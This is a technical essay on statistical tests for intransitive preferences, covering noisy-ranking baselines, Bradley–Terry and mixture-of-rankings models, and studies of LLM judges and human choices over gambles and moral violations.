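All six judges are small or inexpensive models. Brocai and Becker chose them because larger models did so consistently well on these texts that their results varied little.

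### What breaking ties achieves

Wang and colleagues treat two-tie violations as errors to remove. Their judges compared answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The judges could declare a tie, and verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped also counted as ties. Most of the violations came from ties (85–90%, according to Brocai and Becker).

The main remedy in *TrustJudge* adds the probability of each outcome (A wins, B wins, or tie) across both answer orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. An alternative keeps the verdict from the order in which the text has lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a model. The main remedy reduced the share of five-answer sets containing a violation from 54.7% to 17.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o, and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. The perplexity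 method also reduced violations, but usually by less.

If splits count as ties, a coin-flipping judge has at least one violation in 94% of sets of four and 99.7% of sets of five. If every pair must have a winner, those rates fall to 62.5% and 88.3%. Part of any improvement after switching to the second rule therefore comes from the switch itself, because two of the three types of violation require a tie. These percentages are shares of whole sets, so they are not comparable with triad rates.

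In a smaller test on 120 Arena-Hard questions, the share of triads that violated transitivity fell from 18.3% to 5.5% for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over separate comparisons of factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Breaking ties at random might have done about as well. If all the original violations involved two ties, random tie-breaking would leave a quarter of them, a rate of 4.6%, plus a quarter of the triads with three ties. For Qwen2.5-32B, the remedy left 7.9%, and the same calculation gives 4.3% before adding the triads with three ties. Without random tie-breaking as a control, the fall is weak evidence that the judges' choices became more consistent.

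Accuracy also rose, from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. But this measure counts a tie as wrong when the reference verdict is a win for either side, so replacing those ties with coin flips would also raise accuracy, since about half the flips would be right. GPT-5's 78.5% accuracy on pairs with equal scores is better evidence that judges have usable information about close pairs, because coin flips would average only 50% there.

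## Testing whether a noisy ranking explains the cycles

A triad cycle rate well below 25% shows that a judge is not choosing at random, but it doesn't show what causes the remaining cycles. A judge that has one true ranking and sometimes errs also produces cycles, so a researcher needs to find more cycles than such a judge would produce to have evidence of real intransitivity. This noisy-ranking baseline depends on how often the judge errs and on which pairs, so it has to be estimated for each judge and set of items.

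### The simplest case

Suppose a judge has one true ranking and gets each result wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The earlier formula for a position-biased judge then applies, whatever causes the errors:

triad cycle rate = e(1 − e).

An error rate of 10% makes 9% of triads cyclic, 20% makes 16% cyclic, and 50% makes 25% cyclic, the same as coin flips. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya get the same cycle rate for what they call the Condorcet model, in which the better player wins every match with the same probability. The cycle rate does not depend on the number of items, and items in the middle of the ranking take part in no more cycles than those at the ends.

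By this formula, the seven-item example's 11.4% rate of cyclic triads corresponds to an error rate of 13%, or nearly three wrong results out of 21. But the example has only one result out of place, between two items far apart in the ranking. If a judge ranks seven items perfectly except for one randomly chosen pair, the error creates 1.7 cyclic triads on average. It creates four or more if the pair is A and F, B and G, or A and G. Those are three of the 21 pairs, so one random error gives a count at least as high as the example's one time in seven.

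### What the error rate allows

The 25% ceiling also applies to many judges whose error rate varies from pair to pair. It holds for any judge that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if the judge picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. If m is the larger of the first two probabilities, the triad is cyclic with probability at most m(1 − m), which never exceeds 25%. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

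Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the judge pick A over C at least half the time. It allows a triad to be cyclic with probability 50%, for example when the judge always picks A over B and B over C but flips a coin between A and C.

A rate clearly above chance therefore counts against an ordinary noisy ranking. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, applies this idea to the majority verdicts of five raters on sets of four designs. Errors around a shared ranking make cycles rarer than chance, while factions with different rankings make them more common. The chance rate here assumes that each rater gives a random but consistent ranking, so only 21.1% of sets would contain a cycle, compared with 62.5% if coin flips decided each comparison.

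Language models' cycle rates are usually far below 25%, so that ceiling rarely rules out a noisy ranking. Asking each question twice under the same conditions gives a tighter limit. If every answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the triad cycle rate. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, the cycle rate is at most half the disagreement rate, whatever the scores. So if a judge changes 10% of its answers when asked again, a Bradley–Terry ranking can explain a triad cycle rate of up to 5% in a tournament that uses one answer per pair.

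### Why errors fall on close items

A constant error rate is convenient but unrealistic. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which proposes a way to remove cycles from judges' verdicts, assumes a uniform error rate in its theory but acknowledges that real error rates vary with question difficulty and that some cycles may reflect genuine conflicts between criteria.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking the lower item falls from 27% when the scores differ by 1 to 0.7% when they differ by 5. The same pattern appears in *JEV versus LLMs*, where Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, on tasks from seven political science studies. They report that the share of verdicts that flipped fell from 37% to zero as the choice probabilities became more decisive.

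This pattern strongly affects the cycle rate. Pokharel and colleagues analyse a Bradley–Terry ranking in which neighbouring items always differ by the same score. They prove that the expected number of cyclic triads grows in proportion to the number of items, n. The total number of triads grows in proportion to n³, so the triad cycle rate falls roughly as 1/n². The table gives the values for a score gap of 1 between neighbours.

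| Items | Average cyclic triads | Triad cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 12.7% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.2% |
| 30 | 10.8 | 0.27% |
| 100 | 39 | 0.02% |

The judge gets 27% of neighbouring pairs wrong with either three items or 100. With 100 items, however, most triads contain items so far apart in the ranking that a cycle is almost impossible. Of the expected cycles, 81% involve three items within five consecutive places.

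A rate of 1% among 30 items is almost four times what this judge would produce, even though it is far below 25%. But if the 30 items are closely matched, noise alone could produce a rate of 20%.

Under a noisy ranking, adding items lowers the expected cycle rate only if the new items extend the range of scores. The expected rate stays the same if the new items come from the same range as the old ones, and it is also the same in a random subset of the items. The roughly constant rate that Pokharel and colleagues found in subsets of their housing and triage data is therefore not evidence against a noisy ranking.

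### Repeats and majority votes

Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer reduces cycles caused by random error. If a judge errs 20% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong only when at least three are wrong, which has a probability of 5.8%. The triad cycle rate falls from 16% to 0.058 × 0.942, or about 5.5%.

The table compares this judge with one that has no preferences and with one that has a real cycle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.8.

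| Answers per pair | True ranking, 20% errors | No preference | Real cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 25% | 52% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 25% | 72% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 25% | 84% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 25% | 99% |

Repeating the comparisons more times removes the first judge's cycles, leaves the second judge's cycle rate unchanged and makes the third judge's cycle clearer. The direction in which the results change with more repeats is therefore more informative than the cycle rate from any single round.

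Cycles that remain after a few repeats may still come from near-ties. If a judge picks the better item with probability 0.55, the majority of five repeats is wrong 41% of the time, and the majority of 101 is still wrong about 16% of the time. A set with many close items can therefore keep producing cycles long after the errors on the other pairs have disappeared.

Psychologists have used repeated choices for decades. In a 1969 experiment reanalysed in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), Amos Tversky had eight people choose 20 times between each pair of five gambles, with decoy choices in between. He concluded that some of them violated weak stochastic transitivity even after allowing for sampling error. Such experiments are easier with language models, because asking each question in a new conversation prevents previous answers from affecting the next one.

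But repeats cannot remove an influence that is the same every time. If one phrase in a description always tips the model towards G over B, 100 repeats of the same prompt will give the same result. Wasson and colleagues read choice probabilities directly, which is like repeating each question endlessly, and 24 of their 60 tournaments still had cycles. But many choices were not decisive. The model followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only eight tournaments. A small, fixed influence of wording can easily reverse a nearly even choice.

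Varying the prompt between repeats would average out such influences, but averaging can also hide real inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 tournaments, the averages fitted a single ranking for four of the five models. For three of these four (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok), that ranking matched none of the model's individual tournaments.

### Testing one named cycle

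A particular cycle is real only if the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability above one half. Each of these three results therefore needs its own significant p-value, and the evidence for the cycle is only as strong as the weakest of them.

In the seven-item example, suppose the model picks B over C and C over G almost every time, so only the choice between G and B is in doubt. The researcher asks about that pair 20 more times, half in each order, and the model picks G 14 times. A fair coin would give at least 14 heads with probability 0.058, so this is weak evidence for the cycle. If G wins 70 of 100 trials, the same share, the probability is about 0.00004. The original answer should not count, because it is the reason the researcher chose to test this pair.

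The three tests need no correction for multiple testing, because all three must succeed. If the cycle is not real, at least one of its three choice probabilities is one half or less, and a 5% test of that pair succeeds at most 5% of the time. But this method can easily miss a real cycle. If all three choice probabilities are 0.70, it confirms the cycle only about half the time with 40 trials per pair, and 98% of the time with 100.

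A researcher who searches the whole tournament for cycles needs to correct for the number of possible cycles. Seven items form 35 triads, and each can be cyclic in two directions, so there are 70 possible cycles. Dividing 5% by 70 gives a significance threshold of about 0.07% for each pairwise result in a cycle. With 100 trials per pair, an item must win at least 67 of the 100 trials to meet that threshold.

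It is usually better to correct for the number of pairs than for the number of possible cycles. If all the significant results are correct, every cycle they form is real. Seven items have 21 pairs, and either item in a pair can win, so there are 42 possible results and the threshold is 0.12%, or 66 wins out of 100. The advantage grows with the number of items. A hundred items have 9,900 possible results but 323,400 possible cycles.

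Finding no significant cycle does not show that the choices are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that most tests start by assuming transitivity, so they may fail to reject it only because there are too few data. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and checks whether the data rule this out. It measures how strongly the answers contradict each possible cycle, then takes the minimum. With many repeats, a minimum above 4.23 is significant at the 5% level for any number of items. The test needs no correction for multiple triads because the data must contradict every possible cycle.

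Suppose B, not G, wins 14 of the 20 trials, and every other result is nearly unanimous. The lowest value is then 3.3, which is too low for the test to confirm that the choices are transitive. If B wins 70 of 100, the value is 16.5, which is high enough. A result of 14 to 6 is too weak to establish either the cycle or the ranking. The test assumes that repeats are independent and that every pair has the same number of repeats.

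*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses Bayes factors, which can give evidence for or against transitivity. It reports substantial evidence against at least one of two transitive models in 7 of 11 tests of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from 2024.

### Simulating the noisy ranking

A simulation can test whether the whole tournament has too many cycles for a noisy ranking.

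1. Ask about every pair several times in both orders, and count the cyclic triads among the majority verdicts.
2. Fit a ranking model to all the answers, such as the Bradley–Terry model with a term for position bias.
3. Use the fitted probabilities to simulate a new set of answers, with the same number of repeats and the same orders for each pair.
4. Find the majority verdicts in the simulated answers, treat ties as in the real data, and count the cyclic triads again.
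5. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulations with at least as many cyclic triads as the real tournament.

This test checks for unusually many cycles, whereas the test against coin flips checks for unusually few. A judge can pass both if it produces far fewer cycles than coin flips would but more than its own fitted ranking predicts.

Shuffling a tournament's results while keeping each item's number of wins can't test whether there are more cyclic triads than chance would produce, because the win totals determine the number of cyclic triads. The shuffle does preserve the strength of the items without assuming any formula. But every tournament with the seven-item example's totals of 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 has exactly four cyclic triads, so the shuffled count always equals the real one and the p-value is always 1.

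For the same reason, the simulation test is unreliable with only one answer per pair. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give each item an expected number of wins equal to its observed number. Simulated win totals vary around these values, which makes them more uneven on average and so reduces the average number of cyclic triads. The simulated average is therefore always below the observed count, even if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. In the seven-item example, simulations from the fitted model average 1.9 cyclic triads, while the observed count is four.

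Under the Bradley–Terry model, all tournaments with the same win totals are equally likely, so once the totals are known, the number of cycles adds no evidence for or against the model. Repeating each comparison solves this problem because it shows how consistent each result is, which the win totals of a single tournament cannot.

Even with repeats, counting cycles can miss real ones. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items, compared each pair ten times, and added a cyclic pattern to two triads. A test that counted cyclic triads among the majority results detected the pattern 7.8% of the time. A test that measured how far each pair's average result was from the difference between the two items' fitted scores detected it 81.8% of the time. The simulated comparisons recorded how much better one item was, not just which one won, so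 these figures do not apply directly to forced choices. But the counting test has the same weakness with forced choices, because it treats a 6–4 result like a 10–0 result.

The more sensitive test also rejects more often for reasons other than cycles. Singh and Davidov applied it to nine seasons of NBA basketball and, in every season, rejected the hypothesis that a single set of team scores explains the results. Differences between these scores can fail to explain the results even when the results contain no cycles.

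### The strong-transitivity test of Chawla and colleagues

Chawla and colleagues applied this more sensitive kind of test to seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, every model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The last two tasks have correct answers, so a well-informed model should produce no cycles on them. The models saw each pair in four wordings and both orders, with several samples in each of these eight conditions.

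The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For each triad, the researchers rank the items by their average win rate against all other items and label them A, B and C in that order. The deficit is the amount by which the probability of choosing A over C falls below the larger of the other two probabilities, A over B and B over C, or zero if it doesn't fall below. For example, if these two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and the model picks A over C with probability 0.7, the deficit is 0.2. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triads.

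Sampling error alone makes this average positive, because some estimated probabilities will be too high and others too low. To estimate its size under a noisy ranking, the researchers assumed that a choice probability depends only on the gap between two items' average win rates. They fitted a curve that never falls as the gap grows and equals one half when the gap is zero. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data, and calculated the deficit for each set.

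When all the conditions were pooled, the real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. Pooling different prompts can itself create violations, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order. The table gives the median excess deficit across the eight conditions, in percentage points. The excess deficit is the real deficit minus the simulated average.

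| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.15 | 2.59 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.40 | 7.76 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.13 | 3.29 | 1.12 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.75 | 8.64 | 2.41 | 4.14 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.77 | 9.24 | 6.33 | 7.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.79 | 3.93 | 3.03 | 5.51 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.72 | 8.59 | 0.02 | not reported |

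The excess was positive in every condition for all 27 reported combinations of model and task, and every test was significant at the 5% level. This is good evidence that pooling over wordings and orders did not cause the violations. But statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the excess, which varies widely. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on city populations is 0.02 points, too small to matter for most purposes, while OLMo 3 7B's excess on the Moral Machine is more than 9 points.

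### What the strong-transitivity test assumes

The test does not rule out option labels as a cause of the cycles. The models saw items labelled with random letters, but the published procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them in all of that pair's prompts. If a model favours the letter A, it will favour the same item in every wording and order. Across many pairs, this would look like a set of fixed, unrelated errors, which neither the repeats nor the separate tests would remove. Drawing new letters for every question would turn the bias into ordinary random error.

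The simulated baseline is also an approximation of a noisy ranking. Chawla and colleagues justify using win rates instead of scores by assuming that the scores are close together. When scores are far apart, equal gaps in score can produce unequal gaps in win rate. In the evenly spaced ranking described earlier, with 50 items, two neighbours in the middle differ by one expected win out of 49, but the top two differ by 0.73. The model picks the better item with the same probability in both pairs. No curve based only on win rates can reproduce this exactly. Running the test on simulated Bradley–Terry answers would show how often this causes a false rejection.

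A larger limitation is that the test applies only to judges whose noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. Random utility models add random noise to each item's score and pick the item with the higher total. Chawla and colleagues write that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires the same noise distribution for every item, but not of random utility models in general. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) gives Efron's dice as a counterexample. Of these four dice, the first three each beat the next die two-thirds of the time, and the last beats the first equally often. The rolls are independent, but the dice have different numbers on their faces.

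A difference in noise between options can be enough to violate the strong condition. Suppose A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. The model picks A over B with probability 0.92, B over C with probability 0.63 and A over C with probability 0.74. The deficit is 0.18, although the choices follow the ranking A, B, C.

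This could easily happen when a model knows two cities well and a third one poorly. DeepSeek-R1 14B's violations were concentrated in this way, with 13.8% of the triads that included Denver violating strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7% across the city task. Chawla and colleagues interpret such cases as persistent confusion about particular items, and acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could be mistaken for a mixture of rankings.

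The last example also shows that a violation of strong transitivity need not be a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), which Chawla and colleagues adapted, describes preferences as the sum of a ranking and a cyclic part. Suppose the ranking puts A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1 and A ahead of C by 2. A cyclic part of strength 1 adds 1 to each of the first two leads and subtracts 1 from the third, so the leads become 2, 2 and 1. This violates strong transitivity, since A's lead over C should be at least 2, but A still beats C. The choices form a cycle only if the cyclic part's strength is more than 2, twice the ranking's lead of A over B.

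The difference can be large. In one set of comparisons by Denney and DiGiuseppe, weak transitivity held in 98.4% of ordered triples and strong transitivity in 80.2%, while 639 of 82,160 triads (0.8%) were cyclic. Chawla and colleagues say they also calculated the excess for weak transitivity, the condition that cycles violate, but their table of results within each prompt and order omits it. The published figures therefore show that the choices do not fit a ranking with identical, independent noise, but not how many of the violations are cycles.

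## Testing whether a mixture of rankings explains the cycles

A chooser can follow a consistent ranking in every choice and still produce a cycle that repetition does not remove, because the ranking can change between choices. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who regularly offers his adviser two places to meet. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The student begins to doubt her rationality, but she has always picked the place closer to where she was teaching that day, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays.

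Ranked by distance, the places are in the order A, B, C from the first building; B, C, A from the second; and C, A, B from the third. These are the same three rankings as the essay judge's in the first section. If each is used a third of the time, every choice in the cycle has a probability of 2/3.

The adviser is a mixture of rankings, meaning that she draws one of several consistent rankings for each question. Repeating each question more times and taking the majority answer would make her cycle look more certain, just as it would for a real cyclic preference. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at the size of the choice probabilities.

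### How strong a cycle a mixture can produce

Consider the three results "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Any single ranking agrees with one or two of them. It can't agree with all three, because they form a cycle, and it can't contradict all three, because the reversed results also form a cycle. The average over a mixture of rankings must therefore lie between one and two as well:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

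Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), the upper limit is the same as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This condition, called the triangle inequality, must hold however the items are labelled. The six ways to label three items give only two different conditions, which are the upper and lower limits above. Regenwetter and colleagues note that for up to five items these conditions are also sufficient, so if every triad meets them, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those pairwise choice probabilities.

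A mixture of rankings can therefore produce a cycle with three equally likely choices only if each choice has a probability of at most 2/3. The adviser's cycle reaches this limit. The judge in the previous section made each choice in its cycle with probability 0.8. Those probabilities sum to 2.4, which exceeds the maximum of 2, so no mixture explains the judge's cycle.

The triad cycle rate has a similar limit. If the adviser answers once per pair in a tournament, the triad is cyclic with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or 1/3. This is the highest expected rate for any mixture that draws a new ranking for each question. Such a mixture can therefore produce more cycles than coin flips, which a Bradley–Terry ranking can't do. But a chooser that draws one ranking and keeps it for the whole tournament produces no cycles.

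In the seven-item example, suppose the model picks B over C and C over G almost every time, and picks G over B in 70 of 100 repeats. These three probabilities add up to about 2.7, far above the limit. Any ranking that puts G above B must also put C above B or G above C. If the model used such rankings 70% of the time, its probabilities of picking C over B and G over C would add up to at least 0.7, but it almost never makes either choice. Switching between rankings therefore can't explain the cycle. The mixture test would fail even if G beat B only 30% of the time, although the probabilities would then contain no cycle.

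### Weak transitivity and mixtures are different conditions

Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which item in each pair wins more than half the time, while the mixture test depends on the exact probabilities. A chooser can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and fail the mixture test, or the reverse.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the cycle | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
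|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | no | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | no | no |

Another adviser in the story picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.7. If he were choosing by distance, he would be closer to B than to A on at most 10% of days, and closer to C than to B on at most another 10%. He would then pick A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%. So no mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities, even though his majority choices form a perfect ranking.

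Wasson and colleagues give an example of a weak cycle in which A is chosen over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.4. A chooser can produce this cycle by using the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B in equal shares 80% of the time, and their three reversals in equal shares the other 20%.

Passing the mixture test doesn't show that a model has several rankings. A fair coin also passes, because an equal mixture of all six rankings of three items gives every pair a probability of one half. An equal mixture of A > B > C and C > B > A gives the same probabilities, so pairwise choices don't always determine how many rankings there are. Bradley–Terry choosers pass too, because adding random noise to each item's score and sorting the totals amounts to drawing a ranking. Failing is more informative because it rules out all of these choosers.

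### Two meanings of "random utility"

Wasson and colleagues call their mixture test the general random utility model, whereas Chawla and colleagues reject random utility models and then propose a mixture. These positions seem to conflict only because the two groups use "random utility model" differently.

Chawla and colleagues use the narrow sense, in which each item's score gets independent noise drawn from the same distribution. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* proves that such a model always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, so its choice probabilities can't form a cycle.

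In a random utility model in the wide sense, the noise can differ between items, and a shared cause can affect several items together, as the day of the week does for the adviser. Each draw still ranks the items, so any such model is a mixture of rankings. Efron's four dice, each of which beats the next two-thirds of the time, are an example. Rolling all four together always ranks them, because no number appears on two different dice. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is therefore a random utility model in this sense.

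### The test for more than five items

With six or more items, all the triangle inequalities can hold even though no mixture fits. Wasson and colleagues, who used seven items, therefore tested for a mixture using the rankings themselves. They wrote each of the 5,040 possible rankings as a list of 21 entries, one for each pair of items. An entry is 1 if the ranking puts the first item of the pair above the second, and 0 otherwise. A mixture gives each ranking a weight equal to the share of the time the chooser uses it, so the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A mixture fits if some set of weights makes the weighted average of the lists equal to the model's 21 choice probabilities.

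This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software can solve reliably. A mixture fits if and only if the program has a solution. The weights in that solution describe one such mixture, though there are often others.

Listing every ranking quickly becomes impractical, since even ten items have 3.6 million possible rankings. The triangle inequalities remain easy to check because there are only 39,200 of them for fifty items, and one clear violation rules out every mixture.

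When researchers estimate the probabilities from repeated answers instead of the model's token probabilities, sampling error can push the estimates past a limit. Researchers then need to know how large a violation could arise by chance, which psychologists disagreed about for decades.

### The dispute over human choices

The five gambles in Tversky's 1969 experiment ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so a person might ignore that difference and take the larger prize. The same person might notice the 4/24 difference between the first and last gambles and take the better chance, which would complete a cycle.

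Regenwetter and colleagues describe two objections to Tversky's conclusion that some people chose this way. The first is statistical. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the usual significance tests are wrong when the best-fitting probabilities lie exactly on the boundary those inequalities set. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. A Bayesian analysis by Myung and others in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't include mixtures of rankings as a possible explanation.

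The other objection is that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't establish a cyclic preference, because a person who switches between rankings can violate it too. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequalities. Six of his eight participants had choice proportions that violated the inequalities, but the researchers judged only one violation significant (p = 0.01). A second participant's p-value rounded to 0.05. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, which makes it more striking that so few of the violations were clear.

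Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 students who were not selected for being prone to cycles. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each of three sets of five. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the mixture model significantly, fewer than the 2.7 expected by chance at the 5% level. They concluded that people show little evidence of intransitive preferences. But both violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, so they are harder to attribute to chance than two isolated violations would be.

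The test also had limited power against mild cycles. In simulations, it rejected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of probabilities that no mixture can produce, but many of those sets were probably far from any mixture and so easier to reject. With 20 answers per pair, the test would miss a true cycle in which every choice has probability 0.75 more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture that includes some cyclic preferences might fit the same data.

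Their results show that the number of cycles is a poor guide to whether a mixture of rankings explains a student's choices. They built 20 tournaments, with 200 triads in total, from each student's answers to each set of gambles. One student produced 55 cyclic triads (27.5%) and was still consistent with a mixture (p = 0.48). The student with the two significant violations had lower rates, 14.5% and 23%.

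Other researchers have since used the mixture test to check claims about the brain. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the study had used an index not based on a model of choice to identify intransitive people. They reclassified the participants using the mixture test and weak stochastic transitivity. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied the mixture test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose 15 times between each pair of five items.

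### Moral choices in five language models

Wasson and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They tested seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each of six sets contained one short description of a violation of each principle, and the sets differed in how severe people had rated the violations. Five models compared every pair within a set in both orders, giving 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 choice sets.

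The table shows how many of each model's 12 choice sets met three conditions. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The second raises that threshold to 90%.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
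| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Thirty-six choice sets fit one ranking, far more than chance would give. Thirteen sets fit a mixture of rankings, but all 13 also fit one ranking, and none of the 24 sets with a cycle fits a mixture. For these models and prompts, then, switching between consistent rankings can't fully account for the choices in any set with a cycle.

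Some of the 47 failures may be minor. The test is exact, and it is strictest when choices are nearly certain. If a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each, it must pick A over C with probability at least 0.98. A probability of 0.95 would fail, even though few people would call such a judge incoherent. Of the 47 failing sets, 23 contained no cycle. In the fourth severity set, GPT-5.2 followed the same ranking with probability at least 0.9 on every pair in both presentation orders, but it passed the test in only one of them. Wasson and colleagues allowed a small tolerance for rounding but don't give its value, so it is unclear how many sets failed by a negligible amount.

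Position bias may also have caused some failures. In 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity set, reversing the order of the options changed whether one ranking fitted the choices, and in 5 it changed whether a mixture did. It changed the ranking or the cycles in 26. With the fourth set in the original order, Grok ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst offender. In the reverse order, the worst was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman, and the driver came second to last. Averaging the two orders within each severity set would show how many sets fail without the effect of position, but Wasson and colleagues report only the results for each order and an average over all 12 choice sets.

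### How averaging creates consistency

That overall average looks much more orderly than the individual sets it combines. The four models whose averages fit one ranking also pass the mixture test on those averages. All four rank physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the models share a stable moral hierarchy. Gemini's average fits a mixture even though none of its 12 individual sets does.

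Averaging choice probabilities across wordings makes the mixture test easier to pass. If every wording passes, the average must pass too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. But the average can also pass when every wording fails. Suppose a model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A in one wording, and always makes the opposite choices in another. Each wording produces a perfect cycle, but the averaged probabilities are all one half, which fits a mixture of rankings.

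Averaging sets of choice probabilities can create or remove violations of weak stochastic transitivity. An example from Wasson and colleagues uses two sets of probabilities for choosing A over B, B over C and A over C. The first set is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the second is 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Within each set, the more likely choices fit a single ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. These averages pass the mixture test, although the second set fails it.

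The average rankings may capture a general tendency that varies with the details of each situation, but they are poor evidence about what a model will choose in any one set. They could also partly reflect how bad the particular acts were, since people rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in all six sets.

### Gambles in Llama and other open models

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, found much less intransitivity. It tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles, including three from Tversky's experiments. The prompts came in six formats, with the chance of winning written as a fraction or a percentage and the prize written with a dollar sign, the word "dollars" or neither. Each question was run with ten random seeds, for a total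 of 60,000 choices.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, to compare each transitive model with one that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against a transitive model, ten against a mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions of Llama trained for chat or to follow instructions, including 7 of the 60 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. More than half of the 11 came from prompts that combined percentages with dollar signs.

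The low number of failures is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The researchers pooled the answers from both presentation orders, giving 20 answers per pair. A model that ignored the gambles and always picked the first option would therefore choose each gamble half the time. These choice probabilities are in the middle of the range that mixtures allow, so the mixture model would get nearly the highest possible Bayes factor.

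The comparison also tends to favour the mixture model over weak stochastic transitivity. With five items, mixtures cover about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, compared with 12% for weak stochastic transitivity, and a Bayes factor favours the narrower model when the data fit both. The mixture model did better in most of the comparisons, but this could have happened even if the language models had no preference.

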